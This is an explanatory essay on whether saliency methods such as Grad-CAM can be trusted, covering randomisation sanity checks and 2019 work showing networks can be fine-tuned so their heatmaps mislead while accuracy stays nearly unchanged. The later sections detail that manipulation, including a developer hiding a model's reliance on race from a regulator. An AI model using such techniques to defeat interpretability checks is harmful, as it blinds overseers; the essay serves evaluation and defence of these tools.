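# Are sanity checks enough to trust an interpretation method?

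## What interpretation methods do and what it would mean to trust one

An interpretation method takes a trained model, and usually an input to it, and returns an account of what the model relies on or computes. The models here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. Reading those numbers does not reveal why a network labelled one photograph "goldfish" and another "fire engine", which is what interpretation methods are meant to explain. Engineers use them to find the causes of a network's mistakes. A doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and a regulator could use one to check whether a system that predicts income relies on race.

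These uses need the account to be correct, and it is not obvious how to establish that. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that any such method ought to pass. A method passes if its output changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomised. Grad-CAM, a popular method, passes. A year later, in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) altered several networks so that Grad-CAM gave false explanations of them, while the networks stayed almost as accurate as before. They wrote that this "calls for more solid standard for checking the reliability of interpreters", by which they meant interpretation methods. What such a standard must include depends on what the methods compute and what people want from them.

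### Image classifiers and saliency maps

Much of the dispute concerns image classifiers. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a number, the score, for each class in a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. It computes the scores from the pixels in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up with a constant, and usually replaces any negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels on a large set of pictures.

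In the convolutional networks that researchers long used for this work, most layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are large where the filter's pattern is present and small or zero elsewhere. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network often used in this literature, has 512 feature maps, each 14 by 14. The final layers of the network combine these maps into class scores.

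Most of the methods below also need the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one number changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.05, the gradient for that pixel is 5. Training already requires gradients, so standard software computes them for every pixel at once. This takes little computation, which is much of the reason these methods are popular.

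A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel, by its importance to the model's output. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap over the image.

### The main saliency methods

The simplest map scores each pixel by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. If the class score were just $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the map would be $(w_1, w_2)$, which correctly describes how sensitive the score is to each input. Real networks are not linear, and their gradients can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-input example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the map assigns the input no importance, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

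Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. On a linear model this gives $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$, the amounts the two inputs add to the score. In the flat case it still gives 0, since 2 times 0 is 0.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues put forward, does. The user picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input $x$, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

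$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input's score is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

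Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation by discarding every negative value that reaches a ReLU as the calculation runs backwards through the network. The resulting pictures are sharp, but they are no longer gradients of the function the network computes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the method cannot identify anything that counted against the prediction.

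Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the units of each layer in turn, working back from the output to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same from layer to layer. In the basic rule, each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, a unit with relevance 6 whose inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. Other rules also keep the total constant, so LRP is a family of methods.

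SmoothGrad works on top of another interpretation method. It makes several copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps. Gradients can change sharply between pictures that look identical to a person, and averaging removes much of the speckle this causes. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced the procedure with the plain gradient and also combined it with integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

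### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late layer and not on the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its maps respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects while still recording roughly where those things are. The method has two steps. It first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight for the class $c$, namely the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions in the map:

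$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and keeps the positive part:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative part because they want the regions that support the class, and negative regions probably belong to other objects in the picture. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 for VGG-16, which they enlarge to the size of the image. For finer detail, they multiply the enlarged grid by a guided backpropagation map and call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

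Suppose a network takes a two-pixel image and its last convolutional layer has a single feature map with one entry per pixel, $A = (3, 0)$. The class score is the sum of the entries, $3 + 0 = 3$. Raising either entry by 1 raises the score by 1, so both gradients are 1 and their average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by this average and removes any negative values. There are none, so the heatmap is $(3, 0)$, with all the importance on the left. This is correct because the left entry supplied the whole score. Averaging doesn't distort the result here because the two gradients are equal. In a real network the gradients differ from place to place, and Grad-CAM replaces them all with their mean.

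### Why a map is hard to check

Anyone can check a classifier's prediction against a photograph's label, but there is usually no record of which pixels the classifier used to check a saliency map against. This causes most of the difficulty in evaluating saliency maps. Suppose a map for a picture of a butterfly highlights the leaf underneath it. The method may have made a mistake, or the classifier may really use leaves to recognise butterflies. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that would distinguish a faulty method from a faulty model, so they turned to mathematical requirements instead.

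Looking at a saliency map does not show whether it is right about the model either. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A viewer who expects the network to have used the bird in a picture will readily accept an outline of the bird as an explanation. The same habit can hide a real fault. Wang and colleagues describe a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow behind it. A map that highlights the husky would look sensible but would be wrong about what the classifier used.

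Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an interpretation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what drives the model's output. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who already knew what drove the model would not need an interpretation. In their example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. A convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached that forecast may be worse than no explanation.

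Definitions of faithfulness differ in a small but important way. Selvaraju and colleagues speak of accurately explaining the *function* the model has learned, while Jacovi and Goldberg speak of representing its *reasoning process*. These differ because two networks can compute the same function by different internal steps. Jacovi and Goldberg also insist that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any interpretation a person can read is an approximation and must be wrong somewhere, so a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

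Even the degree is hard to measure. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each picture one at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the result with Grad-CAM's map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's agreement was higher but still weak, and the patch-covering procedure is itself a saliency method with no known correct answers to check it against.

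### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Without known correct answers to compare against, researchers fall back on sanity checks, tests that any good method would pass. Each one tests a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be sound, so failing counts against the method, but passing does not prove it sound. For example, a luggage scale should give a higher reading after an empty suitcase is filled with books. If the reading doesn't change, the scale is broken, but a scale whose reading does change may still be off by four kilos.

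Mathematical requirements on saliency maps have the same limit. One common requirement is that a map's scores add up to the class score. In the two-pixel network, the correct map $(3, 0)$ adds up to 3, but so do $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(0, 3)$, and the last of these puts all the importance on a pixel that contributed nothing. Bach and colleagues showed that their own conservation rule has this limit by constructing a way to share out relevance that preserves the total but gives every pixel the same sign as the prediction, so no part of a picture could count as evidence against the prediction. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the usual list of requirements as a whole.

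### Three things trust might mean

The standard an interpretation method must meet depends on what someone wants to trust it for. An engineer debugging her own network needs the method to be right on ordinary models, meaning those trained without regard to how their explanations would look. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) built networks that defeat Grad-CAM, but they say the method is "not 'broken'" in this sense and has proved useful on normally trained models. Still, they worry that ordinary training might accidentally produce a network on which Grad-CAM fails, because the method relies on unknown assumptions about a network's weights and architecture.

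A regulator may also need a method that is right on models someone has altered. Heo and colleagues imagine a developer who discovers that his income-prediction model relies on race. Instead of fixing it, he adjusts the weights until the explanation no longer shows race as important, then submits the model for approval. The model is as accurate as before, and the regulator has neither the original model nor the training data to compare it with. A method that is right on every network engineers normally work with could still be useless to this regulator.

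Trust can also mean that a method is useful for a stated task. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats warranted trust in an AI system as trust in a particular "contract", something specific that people count on the system to do, and the idea carries over to interpretation methods. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on new pictures. Grad-CAM maps suggested that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, a retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The maps were useful for finding the bias, and the improvement is some evidence that they were right about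 the cause.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful, though. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to rely on the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Something a little like this may have happened in practice. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 crowd workers to compare two networks that had made the same correct predictions, judging only from the maps. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the more accurate network, the workers' average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues later found that both kinds of map hardly change when a network's weights are randomised. The workers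 on average favoured the more accurate network, but they may have been responding to differences between the two architectures and not to anything the networks had learned.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore judge a method by whether it suits a particular task. A saliency map that does not depend on a network's weights may still carry some information about the network's architecture, but it cannot help anyone find out what went wrong in training.

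## The randomisation tests and what passing them shows

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests based on this expectation. The parameter test replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, and the label test retrains the network on shuffled labels. In both, the tester applies the same saliency method to the same picture with the real network and the randomised one, then compares the two maps. The idea comes from statistics, where a randomisation test compares a real experiment with a scrambled version of it.

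### Randomising the weights

The parameter test has two forms. In cascading randomisation, the tester re-initialises the top layer, which produces the class scores, by giving it random weights like those a network has before training. The tester then recomputes the map, re-initialises the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights remain. In independent randomisation, the tester re-initialises one layer at a time and keeps all the others as trained. This helps to show which layers a map depends on.

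Adebayo and colleagues' largest experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They randomised the network in 17 steps. They also trained a small convolutional network and a network without convolutions on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, which shows clothing in the same format. The main comparison covered eight methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad versions of the gradient and of integrated gradients.

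They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two of these use Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by score and compares the rankings. The signed version keeps the minus signs, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks near the bottom. The unsigned version drops the minus signs before ranking, so the same pixel ranks near the top, beside pixels that count strongly in favour.

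The other two measures compare the maps as pictures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares them one small window at a time and is high when brightness, contrast and pattern match. The last measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), where a gradient is a change in brightness across the picture. It divides each map into cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. The correlation between the two maps' records is high when the maps contain the same outlines. Adebayo and colleagues also compared real saliency maps with random noise, and the average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures, so a high score does mean that two maps have something in common.

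The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps showed no change on any of the networks, however much of the network was random. They also stayed almost the same under independent randomisation, whichever layer lost its weights. Adebayo and colleagues took a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray and made a guided backpropagation map of one X-ray. They then gave the network completely random weights and made the map again. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who studied the first would have learned nothing about how the trained network estimates age.

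Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The maps also still resembled the originals by unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity, but their signed rank correlation with the originals dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

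In a small example of how both can happen, a picture has four pixels with brightness $(0, 0, 8, 6)$, and the trained network's gradients are $(2, -1, 1, -1)$. Gradient times input gives $(0, 0, 8, -6)$. Randomising the weights changes the gradients to $(-1, 3, -1, 1)$, which gives $(0, 0, -8, 6)$. The rank correlation between the two maps is 1 if the signs are ignored, because the maps are then identical, and −1 if the signs are kept, because the order is reversed. In a large picture with random gradients, the signs agree about half the time, so the signed correlation is near 0.

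Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that the input dominates such products. They multiplied each ImageNet picture by two random vectors, without using a network, and the two products still resembled each other. Gradients often look like noise, so a method that multiplies them by the input may mostly return the input.

Researchers already disagreed about whether the signs should count. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reported in a workshop paper before the full study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* that, for integrated gradients on MNIST, this result came from how the team had measured similarity. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each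 of them a score of exactly zero for any network, and these shared zeros push the unsigned rank correlation towards 1. The correlation fell to about 0.4 when Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, and to 0 when they kept the signs.

The full study reports both versions of the rank correlation. The remaining disagreement is partly about what users see. Someone looking at a heatmap of absolute values cannot see the signs, and to them a random network's map looks much like a trained network's. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people use the pictures rather than the numbers, and they recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. They also say that their reply does not show that these methods are trustworthy.

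### Randomising the labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training pictures, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They trained networks on this data until the networks' answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training pictures. Because the labels were no longer related to the pictures, a network could reach this figure only by memorising them. On new pictures, these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the maps for these networks with the maps for networks trained on the true labels, using the same test pictures.

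If a method's maps stay the same when the labels are random, the method cannot explain anything about the relation between pictures and labels. For example, if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations did not change, the original explanations were not about the diagnosis.

The gradient and its SmoothGrad version changed substantially. Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation changed somewhat, but for a network trained on random labels it still marked most of the digit as evidence for the prediction. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again changed mainly in sign and kept the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

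The label test is in one respect more demanding than the parameter test. It uses a network that has learned a great deal from shuffled labels, though nothing useful for new pictures, while the parameter test uses a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. But nobody knows which pixels the memorising network relies on, so the label test, like the parameter test, can only show whether the map changes.

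### Why an untrained network draws edges

The maps that change little under randomisation look sensible because they follow the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector does. Among the methods Adebayo and colleagues compared, guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to an edge detector's, as measured by SSIM, and were also the least sensitive to randomisation. When the researchers removed everything but the edges from a picture, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps that looked much like those for the full picture.

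A very simple network shows where the edges can come from. It slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ across a grey picture, applies a ReLU at every position, and adds up the results to get a score $l$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's output is positive or zero, so that the ReLU lets it through, and 0 where the ReLU blocks it. Away from the border, the gradient for a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

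The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are on. In an evenly grey area they are all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient, either the sum of the nine weights or zero. Near an edge some are on and some are off, and the gradient takes other values, so the map shows the edge even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in networks with many layers.

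In theoretical work, Nie and colleagues found that under certain conditions guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input picture and gives the same result for random weights. The edge map it produces therefore reflects the picture and the way convolutional networks are built. The map may coincide with what a trained network uses, since objects have edges, but it would look the same if the network used something else.

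### Grad-CAM's pass

The two-pixel network from the previous section shows why Grad-CAM reacts to the weights. Its feature map is $(3, 0)$, and its score is the sum of the two entries multiplied by a top weight of 1. Changing the top weight to −2 makes the score −6 and both gradients −2. The average gradient is then −2, so the weighted feature map is $(-6, 0)$. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero and returns a blank map, $(0, 0)$. This is reasonable, because nothing in the picture now supports the class.

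On a real network, whether Grad-CAM passes depends on how the tester measures similarity. Adebayo and colleagues list it among the methods that pass, and its maps do change visibly. But in their plot of SSIM for Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps are among the most similar to the originals, close to those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that fail. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid to the size of the picture, so any small window of the map is nearly uniform and contains little structure for SSIM to compare. Adebayo and colleagues ask for a substantial difference between the maps but set no threshold, so a reader who had only the SSIM plot could reasonably have failed Grad-CAM.

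A more recent case shows the same ambiguity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own importance map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, where 1 means that the maps are proportional. Yet the patch-level rank correlation was negative, and the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The map therefore fails the test by cosine similarity but passes by the other two measures. The paper concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values. Grad-CAM's maps also fit that description.

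Whether a method passes also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on three networks that locate and name the objects in a picture. Guided backpropagation passed on one, EfficientDet-D0. That network has no ReLUs, so the method discarded no negative values and behaved like the ordinary gradient.

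The smoothed version of guided backpropagation left a checkerboard pattern on an older network, Faster R-CNN, and this kept SSIM high. Padmanabhan and colleagues call this a failure beside one of their figures, but elsewhere they conclude that all the methods pass, because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the SSIM had changed. Readers can learn little from the claim that a method "passes the sanity check" unless the author also names the network, the measure and the amount of change required.

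### What follows from a pass

Adebayo and colleagues offer the tests as a way to reject a method. Every interpretation method has invariances, changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same. If a task needs the output to respond to one of these changes, a user who finds the invariance can reject the method for that task.

Passing a randomisation test shows that a method's output depends on the model's weights or the training labels, but not that it depends on them in the right way. The tests check only a necessary condition, so a method can pass them and still be untrustworthy.

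In the two-pixel network, a method that runs Grad-CAM and then swaps left and right returns $(0, 3)$, which gives all the importance to the pixel that contributed nothing. When the top weight changes to −2, it returns a blank map, as Grad-CAM does. On a full-sized picture, the swapped method is just as wrong, but it gets the same rank correlations as Grad-CAM at every stage of randomisation. This is because swapping rearranges the pixels of the original and randomised maps in the same way, so no rank-correlation threshold could pass Grad-CAM and fail the swapped method.

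The parameter test also makes a very different comparison from the ones users need. It checks whether a method can distinguish a trained network from one that recognises nothing, whereas an engineer usually wants to distinguish two networks that both work, such as one that recognises huskies by their faces and one that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. A method's heatmaps could change greatly when a network's parameters are randomised and still be nearly the same for these two networks.

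Passing the tests is still useful because it makes it unlikely that a method is merely an edge detector, which was a real possibility for methods in wide use in 2018. Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods", but they also wrote that methods which fail cannot support tasks that need explanations faithful to the model. It does not follow that methods which pass can support those tasks, though that is an easy mistake to make.

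### How a pass became evidence of reliability

Many later papers that introduce a saliency method include a randomisation test, and some draw more from it than it can support. In *SUNY*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that, like Grad-CAM, adds up weighted feature maps. It sets the weights by measuring how necessary or sufficient each part is for the prediction. They describe the sanity check as a test of whether a method "can be considered as a reliable explanation to reflect the model's behavior". They randomised a VGG-16 network from the top down, showed the resulting maps for one photograph, and concluded from the visible changes that the method passes. Their introduction cites the check as part of the evidence that the method is "more faithful". The case for SUNY also rests on several other tests, but this one cannot support the claim that the method is faithful.

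Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, make the inference more openly. Their image classifier, HiT, computes its class score as a sum of contributions from separate image patches, and these contributions form its saliency map. When they randomised the network in stages, the correlation with the original map fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. They write that this low similarity suggests the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

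The correlations cannot show this, since a mirror image of HiT's maps would have produced the same rank correlations. The classifier's design is a better reason to take the maps seriously, because each map consists of the terms the network adds up to get its score. Those terms are computed from the weights, so they were almost certain to change when the weights did.

Other papers describe the test in stronger terms than they use in their conclusions. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that scores patterns of different sizes instead of single pixels. They say that the randomisation tests "assess the faithfulness of an explanation", but after testing their method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they conclude only that it is sensitive to the model's parameters, which is what the result shows. The correlation fell less for one version of the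 method, and they think this is because even random networks tend to favour coarse patterns over fine ones. If they are right, part of that version's output reflects the architecture rather than what the network learned.

Reference works can spread the stronger reading, which treats the tests as measures of faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the parameter test as a measure of "fidelity", a common synonym for faithfulness. A researcher could pick the test from that list for a faithfulness score and report a low similarity as a good result.

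Some recent work is more careful about what passing shows. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied cascading randomisation to a range of methods and found that the gradient and Grad-CAM were among the most sensitive on convolutional networks, "though this does not imply that they are faithful". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a checklist of what researchers should report, with at least one of the two randomisation tests and a measure of faithfulness as separate items. It uses the randomisation result only to reject methods, because a method that largely ignores the model's parameters should not by itself support strong claims about how that model reasons.

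## How a model can be altered so that Grad-CAM misleads

The randomisation tests change a network's weights at random, which stops the network from working. In 2019 two teams altered networks so that Grad-CAM's heatmaps would be misleading but the predictions would stay accurate. Heo and colleagues retrained image classifiers, while Viering and colleagues added to a network a component that controls what Grad-CAM shows and, in theory, has no effect on the predictions.

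Other attacks on saliency maps alter the picture instead of the network. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) cites several teams who found that changes too small to see can greatly alter a picture's map without affecting the prediction. These attacks require preparing each picture separately, while an altered network gives misleading maps even for pictures the attacker has never seen.

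### Training a network towards a chosen heatmap

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the network's answers are wrong. Heo and colleagues took networks that were already trained on ImageNet and trained them a little further, a procedure known as fine-tuning, on a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_C + \lambda L_F$$

The first part, $L_C$, is the usual classification loss, which keeps the predictions accurate. The second, $L_F$, is a penalty that shrinks as the network's heatmaps get closer to what the attacker wants. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

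Fine-tuning can change the heatmap because Grad-CAM computes it from feature maps and gradients, which both depend on the weights. The software that computes how each weight affects the class score can therefore also compute how each weight affects the heatmap. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the combined loss, without changing the architecture.

Heo and colleagues call a manipulation "passive fooling" if it makes the heatmaps uninformative, and they tried three versions. In location fooling, the attacker picks a target pattern $m$, with 1 where the heatmap should be bright and 0 elsewhere. The penalty for a picture is the average squared difference between the heatmap $h$ and the target over all $d$ positions:

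$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(h_j - m_j)^2$$

If a two-pixel heatmap is $(1, 0)$ and the target is $(0, 1)$, the penalty is 1, and it falls to 0 if the heatmap matches the target. For photographs, the target was a frame along the border of the picture, one seventh of the picture's width on each side. Objects are usually near the middle, so a bright frame gives no useful information about them.

Top-k fooling penalises any importance that the altered network's heatmap still gives to the pixels that scored in the top k per cent on the original network's heatmap. It doesn't use a target pattern. Centre-of-mass fooling uses the average position of the pixels in a heatmap, weighted by their scores. The penalty shrinks as this centre moves away from its position on the original heatmap.

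### Results on 10,000 photographs

Heo and colleagues measured each manipulation by its fooling success rate, the percentage of pictures whose test value fell in a set range. For location and top-k fooling, the test value is the penalty for that picture, which must be at most 0.2 for location fooling and 0.3 for top-k fooling. For centre-of-mass fooling, the centre must move by at least a tenth of the picture's diagonal, with the horizontal and vertical distances added together.

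Heo and colleagues chose these ranges themselves, by watching how the heatmaps and the test values changed during fine-tuning and deciding when the maps looked fooled. The ranges are fairly generous. A heatmap of 0.5 everywhere would have a location penalty of 0.25, and a map needs to be only somewhat closer to the frame than that to count as fooled. In a square picture, a tenth of the diagonal is about a seventh of the width. A conference reviewer of their paper objected that the success rate measures the change in the maps only indirectly, and suggested comparing the maps before and after by rank correlation. The location rate, for example, compares the new map with the frame and doesn't use the original map.

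The team altered three convolutional networks of different designs, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The table gives the success rates for Grad-CAM on 10,000 random pictures from the ImageNet validation set, which the networks had not trained on. It also gives each network's top-1 accuracy, the percentage of all 50,000 validation pictures whose highest-scoring class is correct.

| Manipulation | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
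|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% accurate | 76.1% accurate | 74.4% accurate |
| Location | 89.2% fooled, 71.5% accurate | 97.3% fooled, 74.2% accurate | 81.8% fooled, 73.7% accurate |
| Top-k | 96.0% fooled, 72.1% accurate | 99.9% fooled, 74.7% accurate | 98.3% fooled, 73.1% accurate |
| Centre of mass | 81.0% fooled, 70.6% accurate | 67.3% fooled, 74.7% accurate | 72.7% fooled, 72.4% accurate |

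All nine manipulations fooled Grad-CAM on most pictures, and top-1 accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points. Someone who had never seen the original network would have no reason to notice a loss this small. The rates in different rows are not comparable, because each kind of fooling has its own test value and range. The lower rates for centre-of-mass fooling may therefore mean that it is harder to do or that its range is stricter.

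The alteration was also hard to detect. Heo and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights of a ResNet50 that they had altered to fool LRP, to see whether the false maps would disappear. The altered network lost accuracy at about the same rate as the original network, and its maps mostly stayed false. Of the interpretation methods they tried, only SmoothGrad was much harder to fool.

### Swapping the elephant and the fire truck

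A bright frame on every picture would make a careful user suspicious, but "active fooling" makes the method give a specific false explanation that could look sensible. Heo and colleagues chose two ImageNet classes, African elephant and fire truck, and made 1,300 composite pictures, each with two elephant tiles and two fire truck tiles in varying positions. The penalty pushed the altered network's map for "elephant" towards the original network's map for "fire truck", and the other way round. They computed this penalty on 1,100 of the composites and the classification loss on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so that the network would stay accurate on all 1,000 classes.

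They tested the result on the other 200 composites. For the elephant map, the test value is the new map's rank correlation with the original fire truck map, minus its rank correlation with the original elephant map. A composite counts as a success if this value is at least 0.5. For example, correlations of 0.7 with the original fire truck map and 0.1 with the original elephant map give 0.6, which is a success.

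On ResNet50, the swap succeeded for 76.0% of the elephant maps and 87.5% of the fire truck maps, and top-1 accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. On VGG19, it succeeded for 70.0% of the fire truck maps but only 1.0% of the elephant maps. On DenseNet121, the success rates were only 4.0% and 0.0%, even though this network lost the most accuracy, 2.7 points. Heo and colleagues suspect that their range was too strict for DenseNet121, because some of its maps looked partly swapped.

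The same reviewer doubted that composites of one pair of classes could show that the attack works for any two objects in an ordinary photograph. The paper includes one real photograph with both objects, an elephant pulling a fire truck at a circus. The altered VGG19 networks still classified it as an Indian elephant, while their maps highlighted the truck. But this is only one photograph, and it shows the same two kinds of object as the composites.

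### Fooling one method by attacking another

Heo and colleagues also altered networks with a penalty on LRP maps instead of Grad-CAM maps, and checked whether fooling one method fooled the other. For this comparison they stopped LRP at the same late layer that Grad-CAM uses, so that both methods produced coarse maps.

Attacks on LRP often affected Grad-CAM too. Centre-of-mass fooling aimed at LRP also fooled Grad-CAM on 49.9% of the pictures for VGG19, 66.4% for ResNet50 and 66.8% for DenseNet121. Attacks on Grad-CAM usually affected LRP less. The same attack aimed at Grad-CAM fooled LRP on 66.3% for VGG19, but only 0.8% for ResNet50 and 21.8% for DenseNet121. Heo and colleagues think that fooling transfers partly because all these methods use gradients in some form, but they have no explanation for the asymmetry.

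Grad-CAM was sometimes more vulnerable to an attack aimed at another method than to one aimed at it directly. On VGG19, the elephant and fire truck swap succeeded for 96.5% of Grad-CAM's maps for each class when it was aimed at LRP, far more than when it was aimed at Grad-CAM. A low success rate for a direct attack therefore doesn't show that a method is safe on that network, since a different penalty may work better.

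This swap may have made the network worse at recognising fire trucks, though. Its top-5 accuracy on them, meaning how often the true class was among its five highest-scoring classes, fell from 94% to 78%. There were only 50 fire truck pictures, and Heo and colleagues consider the accuracy on the two classes similar to the original given the small sample. But the network got eight fewer pictures right, which leaves some doubt about whether it still recognised fire trucks in the same way.

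### How the maps can change while the predictions stay the same

The classification loss depends on a network's scores for the training pictures, while gradients describe how those scores would change if the network or the picture changed. Heo and colleagues point out that two networks can classify the same pictures equally well with very different gradients. Suppose two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have equal values in every picture a network is given. A network with the score $x_1 + x_2$ and one with the score $2x_1$ then produce the same scores, but their gradients are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$.

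In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) describe another way to alter a model, which is to add the same amount to every class score. An image classifier usually turns its class scores into probabilities with softmax, a function whose result depends only on the differences between the scores. If two classes have scores of 5 and 2, adding 4 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. But Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a single class score. If the extra 4 comes from a feature map that responds to the border of the picture, Grad-CAM may highlight the border even though the border didn't favour either class. Piland and colleagues propose a variant of Grad-CAM based on differences between scores, which changed less than Grad-CAM on three of the four networks they altered.

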